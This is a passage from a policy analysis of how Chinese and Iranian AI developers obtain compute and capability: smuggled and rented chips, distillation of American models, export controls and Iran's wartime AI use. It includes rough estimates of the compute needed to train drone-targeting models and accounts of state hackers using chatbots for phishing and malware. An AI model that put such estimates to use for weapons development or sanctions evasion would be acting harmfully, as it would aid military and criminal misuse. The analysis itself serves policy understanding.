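Compute offers a rough way to compare the possible causes. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Suppose that more hardware and better methods together make the frontier's training runs ten times as effective each year. This is a round number, but probably not far wrong. A laboratory that knows everything its rivals know but has a tenth of their compute would then be 12 months behind. More generally, if something multiplies a laboratory's effective compute by *r*,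 it shortens the lag by

12 × log₁₀(r) months

For example, doubling the compute moves a laboratory ahead by 3.6 months, so an average Chinese laboratory with a tenth of the compute would trail by about 12 months. If it trails by only seven, something else has made up the other five, which is equivalent to multiplying its compute by about 2.6.

The next table applies this formula to the sources of compute and to distillation, using the earlier estimates of smuggling and distillation. Each figure is the extra lag a laboratory would have if it lost that source of compute, or distillation, and kept everything else.

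| Source | Assumption | Extra lag without it |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 10% of training compute (1% to 40%) | About half a month (almost none to 2.7 months) |
| Lawfully bought and Chinese-made chips | The other 90% (60% to 99%) | About 12 months (5 to 24 months) |
| Rented chips | Unknown; here, as much compute as all other sources | 3.6 months |
| Distillation | Equivalent to two to four times the compute | 3.6 to 7.2 months |
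| Published work and Chinese research | No usable estimate | Probably more than any illicit source |

The rows can't be added together, because the sources depend on each other. Distilled answers are useless without chips, and chips are much less useful without good methods. The smuggling figure is also a national average, and a company that got most of its chips from smugglers would have lost far more than half a month without them.

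The distillation figure is based on a guess and is probably too high. A laboratory that could not copy Claude's answers would train on other material instead, and would lose only the advantage that Claude's answers have over that material.

The table gives no numbers for published work because nearly everything else depends on it. American companies invented the transformer, reasoning models, and much of what came between them. They published a lot of the early research, and Chinese companies were free to use it. Even when a company explains almost nothing about a product, rivals learn from its release that such a product is possible. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with several times less training compute.

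Chinese researchers have also contributed methods of their own, and a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to look for efficient ones. DeepSeek, for example, has published a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. The company reported training V3, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Chinese companies could buy lawfully until October 2023. If DeepSeek bought them before then, the best-known case of Chinese catch-up needed no smuggled chips for its main training run.

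On this evidence, lawful hardware, published research and Chinese engineering explain most of China's position. Theft and deception may account for a few months of the catch-up. The figure could be close to zero, or most of a year if the higher estimates of distillation's value are right and smugglers supplied 40% of the compute.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

SCSP stresses that convergence does not establish causation. Two countries' scores can converge because one copies the other, because both use the same published methods, or because the leader has a slow year. Distillation alone doesn't explain the timing either. The gap widened in 2025, when DeepSeek was allegedly using American models, and the largest campaigns Anthropic has described came after most of the catching up.

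Faster Chinese progress is equally ambiguous evidence that theft has narrowed the gap. On one index, scaling01 finds that the leading Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. Distillation could be the reason, but it is also easier to catch up than to lead, and Chinese companies may be training their models for the tests on that index. The comparison also covers the two most successful Chinese laboratories, so some of their apparent advantage may be luck. Some Chinese models write very much like Claude, which suggests that they learned from its text, but they could have picked up its style without much of its ability.

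Training the same model twice, once on answers from American models and once on equally well-prepared data from elsewhere, would directly test how much the American answers contributed. Chinese laboratories could do this at full scale, but they have no reason to publish the result. Records of which chips ran which training job would show how much smuggled and rented hardware contributed.

Outsiders could look for sudden interruptions, as Glitz and Meyersson did with informants who stopped reporting. The new American limits on renting chips abroad are one example. If Chinese laboratories that lose those chips slow down about one training cycle later, while companies with their own hardware carry on as before, rented compute was important. But other restrictions have changed at about the same time, so the result may be hard to interpret.

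Hacking may already provide a small natural experiment. Anthropic has made its best models' hacking skills hard to distil, and Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. That would be expected if Chinese laboratories depended heavily on distillation, but they may just have put less work into hacking.

### Copying and overtaking

Copying takes time, so a copier always has an older version of what the leader has. If a laboratory needs two months to collect a new model's answers and three to train on them, it will be five months behind on the day it finishes, even if the copy is perfect. It will be further behind whatever the leader has built but not released. Better spies and faster training can shorten the delay, but copying alone can't put the laboratory ahead.

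A country that steals technology can still take the lead if it adds something of its own. It might combine methods from several rivals, none of whom has them all, or run a stolen model on more chips than its owner has. Kimi K3 ranked first in building the visible part of websites, which its developer, Moonshot, can't have achieved only by imitating models that were worse at it. Epoch AI notes that a laboratory's own innovations are the only way of catching up that also gives it a chance of moving ahead.

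Cheap copying could help pay for those innovations. Research is the main reason AI companies lose money, and a follower that avoids the leader's failed experiments can spend the savings on riskier ideas. China-US Focus makes this argument about weapons, saying that China could build new equipment faster and in larger quantities by imitating American technology, and might eventually surpass the United States. It adds that being behind gives a country only an opportunity, which it can easily waste.

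In a famous precedent, Americans took machine designs from Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries and recruited the skilled workers who could run the machines. The United States later became the world's leading industrial power, but the stolen designs at most helped it get started. It also had a large market, abundant resources and many competing firms.

Central planners in East Germany and the Soviet Union could decide that copying was enough and cut funding for original work. Chinese AI companies are less able to make that mistake because they compete with each other. Any of them can buy the same Claude answers from the same resellers, so a company that wants to beat its rivals needs its own research. That makes the savings from copying more likely to go into new ideas than they were in the Soviet bloc. But testing new ideas takes a lot of compute as well as money,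 and export controls can prevent a Chinese laboratory from buying more chips even when it has the money for them.

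## What Iran has gained

Iran's buyers have had years to find AI hardware on the black market, and they seem to have obtained enough for a small national computing service, but nothing close to what a frontier laboratory uses. The country's leaders want it to be among the world's top ten in AI by 2032, but it is short of both money and sellers. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, can usually find the money for more chips even when they can't find a lawful seller.

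### A place in the top ten

Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, set the goal in November 2021. According to Recorded Future, the roadmap that followed called for $8 billion in investment, 600,000 trained experts and a 12% share of the economy for AI. His son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, wants the police to use AI to analyse data, as The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026) reports. According to the Russian news site Vestnik Kavkaza, First Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref has said that Iran can join the top ten sooner than planned, before the current government's term ends, which would be in 2028.

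By some measures Iran has nearly closed the gap. Press TV's *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026) cites a vice president's claim that it ranks between 12th and 14th. Such rankings usually count research papers, which Iranian universities produce in large numbers. But Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped* reports that Iran's share of AI conference papers has fallen from 1.9% in the years up to 2014 to 0.5% since 2022. Oxford Insights, which rates how prepared governments are to use AI, placed Iran 91st of 193 countries in 2024. Neither kind of ranking measures whether a country can train a large model.

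### Budgets in tomans and dollars

Iranian AI budgets are hard to compare with foreign ones because the dollar figures use different exchange rates. Recorded Future cites one budget of 3.5 trillion tomans (a toman is ten rials), reported as $83 million, and another of 5 trillion tomans, reported as $100 million. These conversions assume 42,000 and 50,000 tomans to the dollar. On the open market in the winter of 2024–25, a dollar cost roughly 80,000 tomans, so the two budgets were worth about $44 million and $62 million.

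Recorded Future greatly overstates the value of a new monthly grant for doctoral students. It converts the 15 million tomans to $3,564, which assumes an old official rate of about 4,200 tomans to the dollar. At the open-market rate the grant was worth less than $200, which is unlikely to keep many AI researchers in the country.

The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* reports that Iranian officials first spoke of investing $20 billion in AI but earmarked only $115 million. That figure matches a January 2025 decision by Iran's National Development Fund to give $15.6 million to universities and research centres and lend another $100 million, so most of the money is loans. Recorded Future puts the AI budgets of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia at about $1.2 billion and $2 billion.

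The institutions in charge of this money have changed repeatedly. The government opened a National AI Organization in July 2024, after a religious and cultural council reviewed 18,000 supporting documents for signs of Western influence. Eight months later, an Iranian news agency reported that the government might dissolve it. A law passed in 2026 establishes the organization as an independent body under the president but limits it to existing funds, facilities and staff, according to Iran's Mehr News Agency. According to the Lebanese news site Al-Ahed, Aref says the law also creates a fund. Both reports can be true if the fund's money comes from other budgets.

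### A national platform built on foreign models

In March 2025 the government unveiled a prototype of its national AI platform, developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The European Union, Britain and Japan have sanctioned the university for its part in military and missile projects. According to Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025), the platform uses open-source software and can work without the global internet. "If they want to sanction us, Iran has already obtained this technology," said Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science.

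He was right, but mainly because foreign companies had given the technology away. The Arabic newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports that the platform hosts more than 20 language models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's. Iranian developers adapt such models to Persian and build services on them. The University of Tehran, for example, made an assistant for the oil ministry that keeps the ministry's data inside the country. By January 2026, 50 to 60 organisations were using the platform. The platform's representative at Sharif estimated that the organisations' apps reached one to two million people and said the servers were close to capacity.

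In April 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, an attack damaged the data centre at Sharif that runs the platform. Aref said the attackers had used a bunker-busting bomb. Officials later told Iranian media that the core software had survived and that they would rebuild the service with help from private companies. The servers are harder to replace than the software would have been, because Iran has to return to the black market for them, while anyone with an internet connection can download the models again.

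### Simorgh, the GPU farm and Sahand

Iran's best-known computer is Simorgh, which Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran unveiled in 2021. It cost about $4.5 million and started with 0.56 petaflops, or 560 trillion operations per second. The state news agency said that Iranians had designed it and that some of the hardware came from abroad, but didn't say where. HPCwire, a supercomputing trade publication, wrote that the processors probably came through the black market or a trading partner such as China. *Artificial Intelligence in Iran* (Atwood, 2025) cites reports of American-made chips and notes that some people called Simorgh a "black market supercomputer".

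Al-Araby Al-Jadeed gives two more recent figures for the whole country's AI infrastructure, a capacity of about 10 petaflops before the April attack and a target of 300 to 400 petaflops for 2026. It does not state the precision of the calculations, which matters because an H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but only 67 trillion on 64-bit ones. The next table therefore converts each Iranian figure at both precisions. The first column (64-bit) is probably right for Simorgh, because supercomputer builders normally quote 64-bit speeds. The second (16-bit) is probably nearer for the other two figures, because AI developers normally quote 16-bit speeds or faster ones.

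| System | Reported speed (petaflops) | H100-equivalents if 64-bit | H100-equivalents if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simorgh at launch, 2021 | 0.56 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Iran's AI infrastructure, early 2026 | 10 | 150 | 10 |
| Iran's target for 2026 | 300–400 | 4,500–6,000 | 300–400 |
| Horinger, China | | 81,000 | 81,000 |
| Colossus 2, United States | | about 1.2 million | about 1.2 million |

The last two rows use Epoch AI's estimates, which are already in H100-equivalents. By these figures, Colossus 2 has 8,000 to 120,000 times the computing power that Iran's entire AI infrastructure had before the attack.

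If 10 petaflops is a 16-bit figure and developers achieve 40% of it, repeating the computation behind DeepSeek-R1 would take

(4 × 10²⁴) ÷ (10¹⁶ × 0.4) = 10⁹ seconds ≈ 32 years

Even on the more generous reading, training would take about two years. With 400 petaflops at 16 bits, it would take about nine and a half months, by which time the model would be well behind the free ones.

The National reports that Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for GPUs, whereas chips smuggled into China in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States. At triple the usual price of a server, 300 to 400 H100s would cost Iran between $34 million and $45 million. Iran could afford that, but thousands of H100s would cost several times the known budgets, which is another reason to think the target is a 16-bit figure.

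Iran also promised a "GPU farm", a data centre for training models. Officials first expected it in early 2025, but Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* reported a later date and quoted Afshin as saying that the government had obtained the necessary equipment. It is unclear whether the farm ever opened under that name. Some of the equipment may have gone to the national platform, which began limited trials in October 2025. If the farm opened, the 10-petaflop figure suggests that it was small.

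The Sahand National Project, which Afshin announced in December 2024, is meant to give Iran its own chip supply. Its first aim is to make silicon wafers of 99.9999999% purity. Recorded Future found satellite images of a new two-million-square-foot plant in Sahand, in the north-west, beside an existing silica factory, and considers it a sign of investment in the region's industry. However, the images show construction under way well before the announcement, and the silica factory's owner also makes glass, so the building may have nothing to do with chips. Pure wafers are also only the raw material for chips, and Iran has no factory that could turn them into GPUs.

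### AI in the 2026 war

Recorded Future concluded in a July 2026 study that Iran's use of AI in the first half of the year had made its existing methods faster without changing its basic strategy, which relies on missiles, cheap drones, hacking, propaganda and threats to shipping.

AI's effect on Iranian hacking is fairly well documented. Google found that a state-backed group gave its Gemini model a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the target to respond. Other hackers used AI to write malicious software, and some of their code contained emojis, which human programmers rarely use. A group probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script for deleting databases before it attacked an American vehicle-tracking company in April. But security researchers who examined one campaign against Iranian activists found that AI had not made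 up for the hackers' haste and weak technical understanding.

Recorded Future considers propaganda the clearest benefit. A group called Explosive Media used AI to make videos mocking President Trump with Lego-style characters, and could finish a two-minute film in about a day. The group says it is independent, but a representative told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer. Posts by Iranian diplomatic accounts, including AI-made memes, received nearly a billion views in 50 days, though view counts are little evidence of whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

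There is much less evidence from the battlefield. Before the war, Iranian commanders boasted that several missiles and drones used AI. Once it began, they emphasised speed and numbers in their statements about missile strikes and hardly mentioned AI. Recorded Future found no public examination of a downed Iranian drone between 28 February and 1 June that identified AI components. Hossein Taeb, head of the Basij militia, has since claimed that AI helped detect warships near the Strait of Hormuz and made missiles more accurate. Tehran Times' *AI has enhanced Iran’s intelligence and targeting capabilities* reports the claim without independent confirmation.

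Iran has probably also used AI against its own people. Leaked company records show that firms linked to the Revolutionary Guard and the intelligence ministry have had FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system that can map whom a person meets, since 2019. An Iranian security researcher believes the authorities used it during their violent suppression of protests in January 2026, although nobody has confirmed this directly. FindFace's maker licensed the system, so Iran did not have to steal it.

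This evidence is uneven. Long internet blackouts hid much of what happened inside Iran, neither side has to reveal what its weapons contain, and an AI component may be unrecognisable after an explosion. The evidence on hacking is better, but it comes largely from American AI companies, which can see only what people do with their own models. If Iranian hackers ran Qwen on a server in Tehran, neither Google nor OpenAI would have a record of it. The study may therefore overstate Iran's dependence on American chatbots and miss military uses altogether.

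### What Iran can get without stealing

Iran made most of these gains without stolen technology. Google and OpenAI do not offer their chatbots in Iran, but Iranian hackers use them anyway. Recorded Future suspects that one group posed as an ordinary IT company to gain access to AI services. Such use breaches the companies' terms and helps Iran evade the embargo, but the hackers get the same model as any other customer.

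Open-weight models are free, and stolen weights would usually be only a few months ahead of them. Iran is struggling to run the free models for all the organisations that want them, so it would gain little from that lead. It also lacks much of the capacity needed to use stolen research.

Drones depend even less on AI chips. Iran's Shahed drones fly to fixed coordinates and were successful in large numbers long before anyone added AI. CSIS's *Preventing Iran’s Military Reconstitution* describes them as deliberately simple to produce, though Iran still needs a steady supply of foreign electronics and engines. American officials reportedly believe that the war left Iran with about 40% of its drones. H100s would do little to help it rebuild the fleet, which will require machine tools, motors and ordinary circuits. CSIS expects these to come mainly from China.

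### What a few chips can do

A small number of chips can still be enough for a specialised military model. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a Shahed that Russia had fitted with a thermal camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots and smart cameras. The drone could recognise a target and steer towards it without satellite navigation. These modules cost from a few hundred to about two thousand dollars each, and a smuggler could carry enough for a hundred drones in a suitcase.

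Training the software for such a drone does not take a large data centre either. ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects in pictures, takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, about a millionth of the computation for DeepSeek-R1. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed could do it in

(3 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 7,600 seconds, or about two hours

A system that finds ships or missile launchers would need larger images and many experiments, but a few smuggled servers could probably provide enough computing power. Collecting thousands of labelled pictures of the right targets, taken with the right kind of camera, may be harder. A laboratory with ten good GPUs is therefore a more serious military asset than its place in the table suggests.

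Partners can supply some of what Iran cannot make. The Wall Street Journal reported that Russia had sent components for modified Shaheds, including technology to improve navigation and targeting. No one has shown that the drones Russia supplied contained AI, but Russia already has an AI-equipped design and has tested it in Ukraine. An Australian broadcaster reported that the Revolutionary Guard may have used satellite pictures in which a Chinese company's AI had marked American bases. If that is correct, Iran got the AI's results without owning the model or the chips, as it might have done with Chang Guang's satellite images.

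Stolen weights would be more useful to Iran if the model were exceptionally good at hacking, where closed models keep their lead for longer. Iran already has experienced hackers who would know how to use such a model.

On balance, Iran needs very little advanced hardware for the military uses it has talked about most, and small-scale theft or smuggling could supply it. Building frontier models would require thousands of times as much, far more than its smugglers have supplied.

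### People, power and the internet

More chips would help only if people stayed to use them. In a 2021 survey, 44% of Iranian graduates and half of those working in start-ups planned to leave the country. The figures are old, and not everyone who plans to emigrate does, but the war since then may have made more people want to leave. The National reported in December 2025 that Iran was losing more young AI specialists, partly because there was little demand for their skills at home. Emigration probably harms the small military projects that Iran could otherwise carry out more than the GPU shortage does, because they depend on a few capable engineers.

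Electricity is a less immediate limit, because 400 H100s need only about half a megawatt, which a few diesel generators can provide. Power would become a serious obstacle if Iran obtained tens of thousands of chips. Iran has plenty of oil and gas, but its grid is ageing and power cuts are frequent. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the country lacks the stable supply and cooling that large data centres require.

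The government's internet shutdowns hurt private companies most. The blackout that began with the war on 28 February was in its third month by late May, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access*. People with connections to the state could still get online through "white internet", and wealthier users could pay for access. A state hacker could therefore keep using Gemini while a start-up in Isfahan could not download a new model or reach a foreign customer. The shutdowns have also driven organisations to the state's own national platform.

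State control also takes up scarce talent. More than 70 professors were working on AI assistants for government officials in late 2024, which Recorded Future considers a misuse of people who could have been doing research. Al-Ahed reports that the new law assigns most of the work to private companies and requires the communications ministry to provide computing power. That could help, but private investors have shown little interest so far. Of 85 Iranian AI companies in one database, 60 had raised no money and 17 had closed.

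The war has also damaged Iran's supply routes. By May 2026 Iran had fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the Emirates, through which many of its restricted goods used to pass. CSIS expects Iranian buyers to turn to Pakistan and the countries around the Caspian Sea, and to buy directly from China. They may find new middlemen fairly quickly, but they will have to compete with Iran's missile and drone makers for foreign currency.

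## What the export controls have achieved and what they cost

The old embargo would keep Iran short of AI hardware even without the chip rules of 2022. Washington wrote those rules mainly with China in mind, so any effect should show there. The argument for them has three premises:

1. The compute a country has largely decides how capable its AI can be.
2. Export controls reduce the compute available to China.
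3. Smuggling, renting, Chinese-made chips and more efficient methods do not make up for the loss.

China is clearly short of AI chips. It is less clear how much the export controls have contributed to the shortage, or how much the shortage has held back Chinese models.

### Whether compute decides who leads

Epoch AI points out that companies with plenty of compute made the biggest advances of recent years. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, reasoning models, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute. Some of these methods also save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. But the same companies can also hire the best people, which may explain some of their advances. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

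More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and ByteDance's Doubao Pro, made inefficient use of their training compute.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, yet Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. If frontier training runs become ten times as effective each year, a 16-fold disadvantage should put China about 14 months behind. IFP attributes much of the difference to distillation. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely, though it draws partly on IFP's research. On these figures, compute matters a great deal, but a good follower can halve the delay caused by a shortage of it.

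Lennart Heim, who led research on compute at RAND, thinks China's best model is the wrong way to judge the controls. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, he compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it can't make many. By this reasoning, the controls limit how many customers China can serve and how many experiments it can run, and Kimi K3's high rankings don't show that the controls failed. This is probably right, but it makes the case for controls harder to disprove, since supporters can dismiss any strong Chinese model as a single product.

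### How short of chips China is

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, while IFP's figure of 4.6 million includes about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

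Huawei's site at Horinger illustrates the shortage, with about 7% of the compute of the largest American data centre. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the site holds 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same electricity, so a Chinese data centre with the same power supply as an American one would do only 40% as much computation. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which is still about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

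China can partly offset this with subsidies. Trivium China (2025) reports that they now cut the electricity bills of some large data centres by up to half, after technology companies complained about the cost of running Chinese chips.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved only about a quarter of the AI chips that companies had applied to ship to China, which is the best evidence that the law is holding back purchases. Chinese executives also admit that they are short of chips. Tencent's president has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow down, and Alibaba's chief executive expects his company's shortage to get worse over the next two years, according to *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* in the Hindustan Times.

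The controls are only one cause of China's chip shortage. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so they could not match American spending even if they could buy chips freely. Beijing has also made the shortage worse by effectively blocking imports of the H200, which Washington now licenses, to make companies buy Chinese chips. Heffernan cites a Reuters report that regulators told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese chips.

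### What Huawei and SMIC can produce

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China already has enough compute for frontier AI because cheap energy lets Chinese companies link four or ten times as many weak chips. He also says that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips, but ChinaTalk replies that this figure includes chips that are useless for training a model, such as those in cars and washing machines.

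Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s. To match Nvidia with chips as powerful as its 2026 average, Huawei would need to make about 39 million, or 26 times its estimated output.

Even the 1.5 million depend heavily on foreign parts. Epoch AI breaks the total down by the memory each chip uses:

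| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory from Samsung, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The chips with foreign memory make up about a third of the units but roughly two fifths of the compute, because the 910C is faster at arithmetic than the 950. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Hindustan Times reports that CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, can use only a fifth of its output of one recent generation of memory.

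Many of the processors in these chips are foreign too. Heim says that TSMC made about three million of them for a Chinese company that hid from TSMC that it was buying for Huawei. He estimates that together they have the computing power of about a million H100s, which is more than Huawei's output this year. These processors may have given China more compute than all the servers smuggled into the country by the end of 2025.

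SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, is more optimistic about Chinese factories. It calculates that they could produce tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them. But China also needs that capacity for phones and other products, and a processor without fast memory makes a poor AI chip. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, in which memory production grows 18-fold, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia may make nearly 100 million two years earlier, in 2028.

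Chinese chips are already good enough to run models. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published figures from its live service on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that with very long inputs, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, compared with 205 on an unnamed competitor's chip, a difference few would notice. However, each Huawei chip earned about 37% as much per hour as the competitor's. DeepSeek did not disclose what the chips or their electricity cost, so Huawei's could still be the cheaper option.

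Training on Chinese chips is harder. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that a team led by Huawei has since used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for the later stages of training on a very large DeepSeek model. This is progress, but a full training run takes many more chips working together for months. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can handle a full run.

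### What smuggling and renting add

Recent estimates of smuggling are higher than the 10% of new training compute that Grunewald and Fist estimated for 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of all China's compute. IFP attributes a fifth of China's current compute to smuggling and nearly a quarter to renting. Losing both would cut China's compute by almost half, which on the same assumption would add about three months to its lag. Smuggling and renting are therefore valuable to China, but the 16-fold American advantage already takes them into account.

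The November rule on remote access should show how much Chinese laboratories depended on renting computing power. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, about six months apart. It expects that interval to double to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person with knowledge of the company, who said capacity inside China could not fill the gap and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has also reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

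These forecasts are anonymous. Moonshot is trying to rent in Europe instead, and other companies may find middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, so small laboratories with no other business will probably suffer most.

The effect of the rule is hard to isolate because defences against distillation have also improved. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and a source told Reuters that those defences were partly why the model was late. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defences mostly slow updates to existing models, while the loss of rented chips will hurt the large training runs behind new ones.

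### Whether controls build up China's chip industry

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has a corridor at his headquarters named after President Trump. In an interview published in November, he asked a New York Times reporter to thank Trump for forcing Chinese chipmakers to become self-reliant, UDN reports. Huawei used to buy about $2.5 billion of chips a year from Intel. It now spends more than $27 billion a year on research and works with Chinese factories and toolmakers on its own supply chain.

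Chinese state media make the same argument. Global Times' *DeepSeek teams up with Huawei* treats the Ascend service as proof that foreign pressure has failed. Huang warned in May 2025 that Chinese rivals were filling the space American companies had left. Business Standard's *Huawei founder dismisses impact of US chip curbs as trade talks proceed* reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, took China's low output of advanced chips as a sign that the controls were working. All of them have an interest in how the controls are judged. Schneider (2025), in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, notes that Nvidia gains by exaggerating Huawei's strength, while Huawei may play it down so that Washington sees less need for enforcement.

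The export controls could plausibly strengthen China's chip industry. Epoch AI describes how Chinese laboratories that have to use Ascend chips report software faults to Huawei, which can then improve the software and attract more users. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) observes that Chinese chip production sped up under the controls, and suggests that scarcity encouraged many of China's efficient methods. Huawei has also brought forward its Ascend 960DT by nine months, to early 2027. If the chip meets its targets, it will roughly match the H200 in arithmetic speed.

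But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and would probably have subsidised one without the controls. Its refusal of the H200 suggests that lawful sales would no longer keep it dependent on Nvidia. The controls also deny Chinese factories the machines that would help them most. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, and China to become less vulnerable to supply restrictions later. Supporters of the controls think the next few years matter most, but someone who expects the competition to last decades has more reason to worry about Huawei.

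### The bill for American companies and allies

The export controls have cost Nvidia sales in China. After the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, sales of that chip fell by $4 billion in one quarter, and none went to China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The drop equalled about 12% of Nvidia's $33.8 billion in data-centre computing revenue that quarter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to 50%, though Schneider cites doubts about the figure. By May 2026 Huang was saying that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China.

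Critics of the controls argue that this money would have paid for American research. So far the harm is hard to see in Nvidia's accounts, since its data-centre computing revenue still grew by 50% in the year to that bad quarter. Memory is so scarce that Nvidia is reducing the specifications of next year's best chip, which means most of the parts it doesn't use for Chinese customers can go into chips for other buyers. The critics' argument will be stronger if demand elsewhere falls and Nvidia has spare capacity.

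Another worry is that buyers will turn to Huawei. In May 2025 BIS warned companies everywhere that using Ascend chips could break American law, because TSMC had probably made them for Huawei under false pretences. Schneider reports that one Chinese data-centre company promptly cancelled a small order. Huawei has too few chips for its customers at home, so it can't yet supply many abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations fears instead that Chinese companies with enough H200s will build data centres around the world and compete with American ones.

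The controls also burden allies, which have little say in the rules. ASML expects about a fifth of its sales this year, including services, to come from China, and the Match Act could require American permission for some of those services. The November rule has already interrupted server shipments to Malaysia and Singapore. So far the effects have mainly been complaints and delayed projects, but the United States needs these governments' help to inspect data centres and investigate smugglers.

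Companies also struggle to plan because American policy keeps changing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says Washington sent mixed signals in January by reopening a route for H200 sales while Congress moved to restrict cloud access.

### Rules that arrived late

Some of the controls' poor results come from how officials introduced them. The 2022 chip formula let Nvidia sell the H800, on which DeepSeek trained its best-known models. According to Heim, bridges connected chipmaking plants on the Entity List to unlisted plants that could still buy advanced equipment. Industry sources leaked the December 2024 memory controls in July 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the controls took effect. Epoch AI calculates that this was enough for one to two million Ascend chips.

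Heim concludes that the controls were "too little, too late" in every case, but he still supports them because they raised China's costs and slowed it down. His examples weaken the common objection that controls don't work because China kept up despite them. If China kept up partly by stockpiling, its progress before 2026 is poor evidence that well-enforced controls would fail. But the examples also give reason to doubt that officials will enforce the next controls well.

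### Whether controls cause theft

Chip smuggling exists because of the controls, since Chinese companies could otherwise order their servers from a dealer. The controls also make distillation more attractive because, as CNAS notes, it frees a Chinese developer's scarce compute for other uses. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier through distillation and loopholes in the export rules.

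Blocking one way of getting chips or model outputs can also push laboratories toward another. A source told The Business Times that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models as it became harder to collect answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Similarly, a laboratory that loses its rented chips has more reason to buy smuggled ones.

Ending the controls would not necessarily end the copying. Elon Musk's xAI trained on answers from OpenAI's models although it could buy all the chips it wanted. American universities have also distilled commercial models, because good answers are cheaper than human experts. Chinese customers use transfer stations because Anthropic refuses to serve them, and it could keep refusing even if Washington allowed every chip sale. Stealing secrets also saves time for companies that have enough hardware, and in the TSMC case the engineers' alleged customer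 was a company in Japan.

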